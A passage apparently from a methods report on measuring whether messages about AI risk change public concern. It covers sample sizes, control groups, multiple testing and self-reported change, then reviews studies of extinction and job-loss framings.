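The campaigner can ask about concern only after the message, or both before and after. Asking twice makes the test more sensitive, because she can adjust for each person's initial concern. If the correlation between the earlier and later answers is r, this adjustment reduces the number of people she needs to 1 − r² times the original. With a correlation of 0.8, she needs only 36 percent as many.

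However, the first round of questions reveals the subject, and people may repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent. Hou and colleagues partly avoided this by using different questions on the same topic before and after. Even if the second set draws more worried answers than the first, every group answered both sets, so this difference cancels out when researchers compare the changes between groups. Researchers can also ask the first questions a few days earlier.

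Every group should get the same main question. If people who read about jobs rate their worry about jobs, and people who read about extinction rate their worry about extinction, the results don't show which text raised general concern more. It also helps to ask several questions about the same attitude and average the answers, because a single answer is noisy. The FrameWorks Institute did this and converted the averages to a 0-to-100 scale.

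Two popular methods, dial tests and MaxDiff, don't measure how much a message changes people's views. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups who heard messages about AI risk in July and August 2026, and concludes that one narrative "works with men and women of both ideologies". Dial tests are a good way to find phrases that annoy people, but people may respond well to a message because they already agree with it. In MaxDiff, respondents repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages, which ranks the messages but doesn't measure the size of their effects.

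### Whom to ask, and what to publish first

Random assignment gives a fair comparison even in an unusual sample. Hou and colleagues analysed answers from 815 English-speaking Americans on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. The results can be correct for them but not apply to people who never take surveys. Baseline concern now differs between Democrats and Republicans, so a sample with too many of either could give a misleading average.

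Testing whether a message works better on one party than the other takes many more people than testing whether it works overall. If half the sample belongs to each party, the difference between the two parties' effects is twice as uncertain as the overall effect, so detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Claims that a frame "works with Republicans but not Democrats" often come from studies too small to support them.

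A researcher testing a frame should publish her hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Without this preregistration, she could look at ten outcomes and six subgroups and report whichever combination came out well, perhaps without realising how many she had tried. *The As-If Machine* lists its planned tests separately from those added later and records departures from the plan. Preregistration doesn't fix a bad control group, and it helps only if someone compares the plan with the published results.

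### How many people

A study can miss a real effect because averages vary by chance. The power of a study is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. They usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time.

Suppose there are n people in each of two groups, and write σ for the standard deviation of their answers. The difference between the averages then has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of

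σ × √(2/n).

With 200 people per group, that is 0.1σ. To be significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push the observed difference below the line half the time. For an 80 percent probability of clearing it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest effect the study can reliably detect is therefore

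(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1σ = 0.28σ.

On a yes/no question where about half say yes, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so 0.28 standard deviations is 14 points. To find the sample needed to detect 3 points, turn the formula round:

n = 2 × (2.8 × 50 / 3)² ≈ 4,400 per group.

| People per group | Smallest reliably detectable effect | On a yes/no question near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 standard deviations | 20 points |
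| 200 | 0.28 | 14 points |
| 300 | 0.23 | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6 points |
| 4,400 | 0.06 | 3 points |

Groups of 200 to 300 are common. *The As-If Machine* aimed for groups of 300, which gives the same 0.23 as the table. The research group Social Change Lab originally budgeted for about 1,600 people across eight conditions, or 200 each, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The lab's British trial ended up with 3,467 people, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

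Suppose an extinction message raises concern by 0.3 standard deviations and support for a pro-regulation candidate by 3 points, which would be enough to decide many elections. A study with 200 people per group has about an 85 percent chance of detecting the effect on concern, but only about a 9 percent chance of detecting the effect on votes. It will most likely find that the message raises concern and wrongly conclude that it doesn't change votes.

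The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, helps prevent this mistake. If 51 percent of the message group and 50 percent of the control group would vote for the candidate, the estimated effect is 1 point, but the interval might run from about −9 to +11. Such a study rules out a very large effect, but it can't distinguish a useless message from one that would win a close race.

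The few small studies that do find an effect on votes exaggerate it. With 200 people per group, only differences of about 10 points or more are statistically significant. If the true effect is 3 points, every significant result exaggerates it at least threefold. A campaigner who hears of a 12-point swing from a study of this size should expect a larger study to find a much smaller one.

The yes/no format is part of the problem, because someone can come to like a candidate more without switching to them. Asking people how likely they are to vote for each candidate, on a scale from 0 to 10, can detect smaller shifts. But votes decide elections, so the campaigner would still have to show that those shifts change some votes.

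Researchers sometimes want to show that a message has no effect. To check that their test could detect a change, Hou and colleagues gave an extra group a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe dangers from AI, and the test did detect one. They then calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, and found that human-like language had either no immediate effect or a small one. This is much better evidence than a nonsignificant result alone. However, the Doomsday packet was a strong intervention, so detecting its effect doesn't show that the test could detect a weak one.

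### Testing many frames at once

If a researcher compares one useless message with a control group, there is a 5 percent chance of a false positive, a significant result produced by luck. With seven useless messages, the chance of at least one is up to

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30 percent.

The true figure is somewhat lower when all seven frames share a control group, because their results then tend to rise and fall together. Measuring more outcomes produces more false positives. Seven frames and five outcomes give 35 tests, and on average nearly two of them would be significant by chance even if no frame had any effect.

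The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With seven frames, a result then counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.7 percent of the time. This reduces power, so with 200 people per group the smallest reliably detectable effect rises from 0.28 to 0.35 standard deviations. FrameWorks Institute doesn't mention a correction in its account of its analysis, and it treats results below a 10 percent threshold as "marginal" effects. If seven frames had no effect, that threshold would give up to a 52 percent chance of at least one false positive. However, FrameWorks Institute says it doesn't usually base recommendations on marginal effects.

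Every frame is compared with the control group, so it makes sense to put more people in that group. With 1,600 people and seven frames, assigning about 440 people to the control group and 165 to each frame lowers the smallest detectable effect (before any correction) from 0.28 to 0.26, but makes comparisons between frames slightly less precise.

If one message has a statistically significant effect and another doesn't, that doesn't show the first works better, though readers often assume it does. Suppose a jobs message raises concern by 0.22 standard deviations, which is significant, and an extinction message raises it by 0.18, which is not. The difference between the two is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.1, so the study gives no good reason to prefer either.

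### Ceilings, guesses and skimming

A message can also look weak because people were already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that agreement with the CAIS statement rose only from 93 to 96 percent among the book-talk audience at Harvard, when it could have risen by at most seven points. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent, so looking only at total agreement would miss most of the change.

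This ceiling effect can favour one frame over another. In the ABC News poll, for example, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking and 33 percent a high risk of extinction. If each message were tested on belief in its own danger, the extinction message would have 67 points of room to rise and the hacking message 27. A finer scale helps, as does a general question to which few people give the highest answer.

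Respondents may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. At Harvard, the speaker, Nate Soares, was also one of the study's two authors. He and his co-author acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report more risk, and that anonymous answers only reduce this pressure. Nine of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. This difference is consistent with newcomers having learned something, but experts may also be less inclined to defer to a speaker.

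A campaigner can make the purpose harder to guess by describing the survey in general terms and mixing in questions about other subjects. Comparing two warnings also helps, because both groups will guess that they are supposed to be worried, so that guess is less likely to explain a difference between them. People are also less likely to do something that takes effort, such as signing a real petition, just to be polite.

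Some participants don't read the message. If a fifth of the group skip it, the measured effect is 80 percent of the effect on those who read it, and the researchers need about 56 percent more people to detect it than if everyone had read it. The FrameWorks Institute removed anyone who finished in under a third of the median time, gave every item the same rating or typed nonsense. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right.

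Excluding people after they have read the message can undo the random assignment. In Hou's study, 38 of the 200 people who read the plainly worded packet on language models (the systems behind chatbots) failed the reading test, compared with 25 of the 200 who read about the same systems in human terms and 3 of the 100 who read the Doomsday packet. The people who remained may have been more careful readers in some groups than in others. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. It is safer to check attention before anyone sees a message, and to report results for everyone as well, including those who fail the check. The effect across everyone may be weaker but more realistic, because the public also skims messages.

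### What Noah Wilson's pilot found

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson describes a small study that seems to show that raising concern about AI is easy. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts about catastrophic risk, with 25 people per text. Twenty of the 100 were his friends and family, and he recruited the rest on Prolific. The whole survey, including the reading, took them about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned, and 21 percent said "much more". Wilson calls it a definitive finding that short texts can change how concerned people are.

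The study had no control group, and Wilson didn't ask how concerned people were before they read. The 79 percent comes from a single question about whether the reading had "impacted" their concern about catastrophic risks. This measures self-reported change, which can be very different from actual change.

Graham and Coppock (2021) explain in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people who are asked how their opinion changed often report their current opinion instead. In 2017 a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him, and 29 percent said more likely. Most of them presumably meant that they supported him anyway.

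Graham and Coppock tested this with Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator accused of sexual harassment. Asked directly, 87 percent of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. The researchers also ran an experiment in which some people read about Cornish with the accusation and others without it. The accusation lowered Republicans' support by two points on a seven-point scale but changed Democrats' support by only 0.02 points, because he had no support among them to lose.

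*Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* confirms that self-reported change pointed in the opposite direction from measured change in 12 of 20 such comparisons. Some of the measured effects were so close to zero that their direction means little, but a method that does no better than chance is still not much use. The problem also affects questions about worry. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* reports the company's own test after a new COVID variant emerged. In one group, 39 percent said yes when asked whether they had become more concerned. Another group rated their current concern and then what it would have been without the news, and on that measure only 17 percent had become more concerned.

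Someone in Wilson's study who was already worried about AI could therefore have ticked "more concerned" just to express that worry. His answer options encouraged this, since three of the five were degrees of "more concerned" and only one was "less concerned". A person clicking at random would have reported more concern 60 percent of the time.

Wilson also reports an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. But this number measures how much the four texts differed from one another. If all four had doubled everyone's concern, it would have been zero. With four groups of 25, chance alone typically produces an f of about 0.18 even when the texts are equally effective, and his test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.18). The story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but people spent over four minutes on that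 survey, compared with about a minute and a half on the one about expert opinion. If the story was more effective, the extra time may have been the reason.

Wilson presents this as a pilot and names the small sample as its main limitation. A larger sample would not have fixed the main problem, which is that people could misreport whether they had changed their minds. The statistician Lumley (2022) recommends asking the same question over time instead of asking people whether they have changed their minds. Doing that with a control group would have answered Wilson's question. He paid about $126 for 80 people, or $1.57 each. At that price, he could have tested one text against a control group, with 200 people in each group, for about $630. Detecting a 3-point change in votes would have cost nearly $14,000.

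### A checklist for claims that a frame works

| Check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did researchers assign people at random to the message or a control group? | The result may reflect who saw the message, or other news at the time. |
| Did everyone answer the same question about their current view? | A share who "became more concerned" may only be the share who are concerned. |
| Did the control group read something comparable? | The effect may come from reading anything about AI. |
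| Did the texts match in length, tone and source, with several per frame? | The result is about particular texts, and the frame may deserve neither credit nor blame. |
| Is the outcome the one the claim is about? | An effect on concern is not evidence of an effect on votes. |
| For a claim of no effect, is the confidence interval narrow enough to rule out an effect worth having? | The study can't settle the question. |
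| For a claim that one frame beats another, did researchers compare the two directly? | The gap between them may be chance. |
| Did they plan the main test in advance and correct for the number of frames and outcomes? | Treat the winner as a candidate for a new test. |
| Did people have room to become more concerned? | A small effect may be a ceiling effect. |
| Did the groups lose similar shares of people to exclusions? | The remaining groups may no longer be comparable. |
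| Did researchers ask again days or weeks later? | The claim holds only for the minutes after reading. |

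## What extinction messages do to concern

People who have just read or watched a warning that AI could cause human extinction rate that danger somewhat higher than before. The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments. Several smaller studies with weak control groups or none also found an increase. It is much less clear whether such warnings also make people more worried about AI in general, because researchers have mostly asked about extinction.

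### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested what they call the distraction hypothesis. Critics of extinction warnings argue that attention is limited, so the more people think about extinction, the less they think about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. If this is true of individuals, someone who has just read about extinction should rate those immediate harms lower than someone who hasn't.

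Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. They balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice. Each message group saw five news headlines with a few lines of text under each. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. To keep the tone the same across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

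The control group saw no headlines at all, so its difference from the extinction group may partly reflect having read anything about AI.

### What the extinction headlines changed

The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. "Capability" is the question about how likely AI is to cause, or be capable of causing, a harm. The adjusted P values account for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested; they preregistered 69.

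| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
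| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

The intervals are calculated from the unadjusted P values. For example, the rise of 0.31 has a P value of 0.04, so it is about 2.05 standard errors from zero. One standard error is therefore about 0.15, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Where the P value rounds to 0.00, the table gives the widest interval consistent with that rounding, so the true interval is probably narrower.

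The extinction headlines modestly raised people's rating of AI's capability for existential harm. On the five-point scale, the average rose by about a quarter of a point, as it would if one reader in four moved up a point and the rest stayed where they were. On the ten-point scale, the rise was a smaller fraction of the range and, after correction for multiple tests, could be due to chance.

Six of the seven estimates for the immediate harms are positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts negative ones. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought that the immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. A harm such as biased hiring software may seem less serious when compared with extinction. The fall narrowly missed significance after the correction. In June, the same question showed a rise of 0.11, with an interval that excludes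 a fall as large as May's. The two estimates average about −0.15, which could be due to chance, but a small effect of this kind remains possible.

Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction and conclude that people can worry about both kinds of risk at once. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says public debate shouldn't be "either-or". Their conclusion fits the data well as a claim about what individuals believe just after reading.

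### Which risks people rated higher

The other main finding is that respondents rated immediate harms above existential ones for both capability and likelihood. This had little to do with the headlines, since it held both in the control group and among people who had just read five headlines about catastrophe. The quarter-point rise those headlines produced was too small to close the gap.

Campaigners for extinction messages can cite the rise. Those who favor everyday-harm messages can cite the gap, but it is poor evidence about which message to use because it shows what people already believe, not how far a message would move them.

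Hoes and Gilardi write that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks, but they base this on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, not worry. An airline passenger may fear a crash more than a delay while knowing that a delay is far more likely. Some respondents may likewise have thought extinction improbable but feared it more than anything else on the list.

The roughly equal impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Taken literally, they mean that respondents consider the death of everyone about as significant as misinformation. The scale may have hidden a larger difference, since someone who gives misinformation an 8 has only two points left to express how much worse extinction would be.

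### What a headline shown once cannot settle

The editors of Nature were worried about regulation and public debate, where attention is scarce. A month that a parliament spends on one bill is unavailable for another, whereas survey respondents can rate both risks highly. Rankings would force respondents to choose. Hoes and Gilardi included some rankings among their outcomes, but they judge the distraction hypothesis by the separate ratings of each risk.

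Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument himself, distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy. He now thinks neither has happened. The policy record from 2023 is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, five months after the CAIS statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Nobody knows what either government would have done without the extinction warnings.

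An experiment lasting a few minutes also provides little evidence about the effects of repeated exposure. Someone who reads about extinction every week for a year might stop reading about bias, or might start following all news about AI. In everyday life, people also choose what to read, and they might click on an extinction story instead of another one. Hoes and Gilardi assigned each group its headlines, so this couldn't happen in their experiment.

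Finally, their finding that extinction messages don't distract from everyday harms is some reassurance to people who work on bias and job losses. People who work on extinction risk might have the opposite fear, that constant talk of everyday harms makes extinction seem less pressing, and the finding doesn't rule that out.

### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants the public to know more about extinction risks, has tested complete articles and videos. Its *Paper Summary* reports ten surveys that Alexia Georgiadis ran in December 2022. In each survey, 50 people read an article or watched a video, for a total of 500 American and Dutch participants. The items included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning, a video of Elon Musk, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The study had no control group.

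Before and after the item, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. A person counted as more aware if they named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. By this measure, awareness rose in 26 to 64 percent of people, depending on the item, and in 40 percent on average. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

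The awareness measure tends to overstate the messages' effect. It counts people who moved AI up but treats those who moved it down the same as those who left it in place, so random changes can only add to the total. It also partly tests memory, because people had just spent several minutes on an item about AI and extinction. The probability estimates avoid the first problem because decreases lower the average, but without a control group, some of the rise could still come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

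The Observatory repeated the study in April 2023 with seven items and 350 Americans, and added a question about how concerned people were about extinction from AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x risk in the news* gives these results:

| Item | Became more aware | Mean probability of extinction | Mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about +8 points | +1.5 |
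| CNN | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about +4 | +0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about +8 | +0.7 |

The Observatory plausibly suggests that the source matters. More than 80 percent of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55 and 62 percent in the two Fox News groups. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x risk?*, an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, also found that a message's credibility was important for raising perceived risk.

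But the evidence in the table is weak. With 50 people per item, the gap between 52 and 30 percent has a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 41 points. The best and worst of seven items will also usually look different by chance, even if all seven are equally good. Trust in the outlet also can't explain why one article raised the average probability by 11 points and another in the same magazine raised it by 4.

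The result for Fox News may also depend on the audience. According to a reader's comment on Existential Risk Observatory's first study, 74 percent of Prolific users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A campaigner trying to reach Republicans shouldn't avoid Fox News based on a sample like that.

These changes in concern, of 0.7 to 1.5 points, are much larger than the differences in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Whole articles and videos may well be more persuasive than headlines, but the lack of a control group would also make the changes look larger, and no one can tell from these studies how much each contributed.

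### When an argument does not persuade

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found a much smaller change in 2024 when it showed Americans short arguments. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. They estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or become "substantially disempowered", read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the texts contained reasons to think AI is dangerous. The eleventh, a control, contained only an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

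In the main round, 65 percent of people gave the same probability twice, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The average probability rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the texts had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would still occur about 6 percent of the time in a sample of this size, so even the direction of the effect is not quite certain.

Respondents rated the text on music the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising the probability. They may have found it compelling because they agreed that AI will make a lot of music. This is a good reason for anyone testing messages not to rely on ratings of how compelling a text is.

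The text that appealed to expert opinion did worst at raising the probability, probably because it suggested that experts put the risk at around 5 percent. Half the respondents had given 11 percent or more before reading anything. Someone who starts at 20 percent and trusts experts should become less worried after reading the text, though it could alarm someone who starts at 1 percent. Campaigners who quote a probability therefore need to know what their audience already believes, or they can leave the number out, as the CAIS statement does.

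Even without a number, a good argument can lower someone's estimate of the risk. A reader may have assumed that the scientists who warn of extinction have some kind of proof, and then find that the case rests on speculation about future systems. Another reader may have already taken the argument into account. Both could rate the argument as fairly strong and have no reason to raise their estimates.

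Counterarguments made a large difference. In the first round, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. In the rounds without objections, more people raised their probability than lowered it. The first round was tiny, but the result should worry campaigners, because people will object to a message once it is public, even if it works alone in a survey.

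Some of the changes in people's answers were probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, presumably because hitting the same spot twice is hard. Each text had only about 45 readers in the main round, too few for a reliable ranking. The texts that did best were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as the speed of change, and those about AI as a rival to humanity did less well, but this pattern needs a larger test.

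### Newcomers and experts

In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander describes a 2016 experiment on more than 3,000 of his readers. Each person read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about the danger from superintelligent AI, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

Average concern about AI risk rose by about 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. People who read an essay on AI were significantly more concerned than those who read the placebo, and no AI essay clearly raised concern more than the others. After a month, about two-thirds of the effect remained among participants who answered again, but more than a third had dropped out.

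The experiment was large and had a proper control text, but its participants were unusual. Only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60 percent knew it at least fairly well. They also liked Alexander's writing and could guess what he hoped to find, as a reader pointed out in the comments. Alexander asked only half the sample about their concern beforehand, so the other half had no earlier answer to adjust, and both halves changed in the same way. This makes it less likely that being asked twice explains the change, but participants who wanted to please him could still have given higher numbers.

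He found no clear difference between newcomers and the well informed. Concern rose by 0.8 points among people with only a little familiarity and by 0.5 points overall, but he thought chance could explain the gap.

The Harvard event of March 2026 is a more recent test, and its effect varied widely with how much attendees already knew. They heard a 13-minute talk, then a 35-minute conversation in which the moderator raised counterarguments, and then audience questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the average estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by 12 points among people who had known a little about the subject, 10 points among those with moderate knowledge, and 3 points among those who had read or heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among self-described experts, but there were only ten of them,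 and two account for the whole fall.

Across all 89 people, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People chose from seven wide bands, so the median's larger rise, from 50 to 70, was a move of only one band. Fifty-four of the 89 chose the same band both times.

The audience was self-selected, so these numbers are hard to generalize. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the argument were more likely to skip the second, the average rise is too high. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers are not forecasts of what will happen.

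People who work on AI seem hard to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, and randomly assigned each one of four readings. Three of these were an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell sets out his worries about AI, a dramatic scenario of the near future, and an older warning about several technologies. The fourth, a WIRED article that avoided discussing extinction, was the baseline. Concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly after the readings, but not significantly.

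Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect a difference between two texts only if it was very large, at least around 0.8 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.5 after adjusting for earlier answers. Field thinks the weak response may reflect settled worldviews. That may be right, but the study would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found among the public.

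If newcomers do respond more, extinction messages may become somewhat less effective as the subject becomes familiar. The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans on Prolific its open question about the causes of extinction several times since 2022. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share naming AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent later in 2026. The title overstates the result, because a sample of 300 Prolific users doesn't represent the American public, and the Observatory itself doesn't think the 34 percent means much in isolation. The trend is more informative, since the question and the source of respondents stayed the same.

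It also contrasts with the Reuters/Ipsos polls, in which American voters' fear for the future of humankind barely changed between August 2025 and October 2026. The two series suggest that the news made extinction by AI come to mind more easily without making more people fear it when asked. This inference is only tentative, because the series sample different populations.

### Extinction concern and general concern

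| Study | Sample | Message | Control group | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons, 2024 | Five headlines | No headlines | AI's capability for existential harm (1–5) | +0.25 to +0.28 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | 500 Americans and Dutch | One article or video | None | Probability of extinction from AI | +6.8 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 Americans | One article or video | None | Concern about extinction from AI (0–10) | +0.7 to +1.5 |
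| AI Impacts | About 500 Americans, 2024 | One short argument | Text on AI and music | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 points |
| Slate Star Codex | Over 3,000 blog readers, 2016 | One long essay | Unrelated essay | Concern about AI risk (1–10) | About +0.5 |
| Field | 111 AI experts | One short reading | News article on AI | Agreement with statements about AI risk | Slight, not significant |
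| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 people at a Harvard book talk, 2026 | Talk and discussion | None | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | +6 points |

An extinction message raises concern about extinction, at least for a few minutes. Most of the randomised evidence for this shows a change in belief, with people becoming more willing to think that AI could cause extinction. The direct evidence on worry comes from the Observatory, which had no control group, and from Alexander's readers, who are an unusual group.

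Extinction messages may raise general concern a little, and there is no sign that they lower it. The best clue is that Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines also tended to raise people's ratings of AI's capability for immediate harm. If a warning about extinction makes AI seem more powerful, people could become warier of everything it does. But only the February result survives the correction for multiple tests, and these ratings don't measure overall worry. People answering Alexander's question about "AI risk" had just read an essay on superintelligence, so they would have taken it to mean risk from superintelligence rather than from AI in general.

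A message can raise concern about extinction and still do worse than other messages. Existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in a test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran with 1,063 people, and Engagious recommends leaving catastrophe until the end, after jobs, data centres and harm to children. These results are about which messages people respond to best, so an extinction message could still make its readers somewhat more afraid of extinction.

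Testing the effect on general concern would be simple but expensive. Researchers would need roughly 2,300 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 points on a five-point scale, about the size of the spillover onto immediate harms in June, assuming answers had a standard deviation of 1.2.

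## What job-loss and warfare messages do to concern

In late 2024, before seeing any message, 66 percent of respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next five years, and 24 percent expected it to create more (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*). Most people who hear a warning about jobs already believe it, which is not true of a warning about extinction.

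Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority of Americans and Germans saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own job prospects. Messages about job loss affect these two worries differently, so a study's results depend on which one the researchers measured.

### Warnings about jobs in general

Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment on 11,418 people in the three countries. One group read three paragraphs by a fictitious politician, who predicted that automation and AI would worsen working conditions and reduce the number of jobs, and promised to protect workers. Other groups read an optimistic statement or one that combined both views, and a control group of 3,304 read nothing. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so few can have just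 skimmed it.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave two arguments for their view. In the control group, 64 percent wanted intervention. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points (95 percent interval roughly 4 to 9) and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6, leaving the two groups about 9 points apart. Both statements were about AI and jobs, so the gap must come from their content rather than their topic.

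The pessimistic statement also raised the share of people who mentioned job losses in their arguments by 12.1 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of worry than it seems, because people who have just read about job losses may mention them without having become more worried.

The experiment may understate the effect of such a message on someone who wasn't already thinking about AI. Before the statements, everyone, including the control group, had answered several questions about AI and employment and written a short opinion on how AI was changing jobs. The statement could only add to whatever worry those questions had already raised.

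Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and asked how worried they were. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts together raised concern about technological unemployment, but that the earlier dates generally didn't raise it more than the later ones. When Menon and Zhang compared each forecast separately with the control group, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. They suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible, which is plausible, but the difference between the dates may be chance. The safer conclusion is that the experiment gives campaigners no reason to make job losses sound imminent.

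UC Merced's press release on this study is titled *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI, Even When Told It Could Happen Soon*. The experiment doesn't support the first half of that title, because many people may be worried even if a message hardly changes how worried they are.

Information about jobs can also reduce concern. Arntz and colleagues gave some participants scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market, and these people became less concerned, presumably because the findings were less alarming than what they had believed. A campaigner who quotes a careful forecast of job losses may therefore calm an audience that expects mass unemployment. Expert estimates of extinction risk can have the same effect.

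### Why a warning about jobs can seem weak

People may have heard the warning many times. Someone who has read for three years that AI will replace office workers has already taken this into account, and another paragraph about it gives her no new reason to change her mind. Or she may already be giving the highest possible answer, so the message can't raise it.

This ceiling effect can make a jobs message look worse than an equally persuasive one about extinction. Suppose each message convinces one in ten of the people who don't yet see a high risk of the danger it describes. In the ABC News poll, those people made up 35 percent of Americans for job losses and 67 percent for extinction. The share who see a high risk would therefore rise by 3.5 points for job losses and by 6.7 points, almost twice as much, for extinction.

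A campaigner can correct for this by dividing the effect by the room available. If a share b of the control group already agrees, and the message raises agreement by d, then the share of the remaining people it convinced is

d / (1 − b),

assuming that nobody moved the other way. For the pessimistic statement in Battiston's experiment, this is 6.7 / 36, or about 19 percent. Nearly one in five people who would otherwise have opposed intervention came to support it, which sounds much more impressive than 6.7 points. The correction isn't perfect, though. When two-thirds of the public already believe something, the other third may be unusually hard to convince.

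Battiston and colleagues also compared people by what they had written before seeing a statement. About 37 percent were pessimistic about AI and jobs, 11 percent were optimistic, and the rest were balanced or had no clear opinion. The rise in mentions of job losses came mostly from the optimists. This fits both explanations, because optimists had more to learn from the warning and more room to change their answers.

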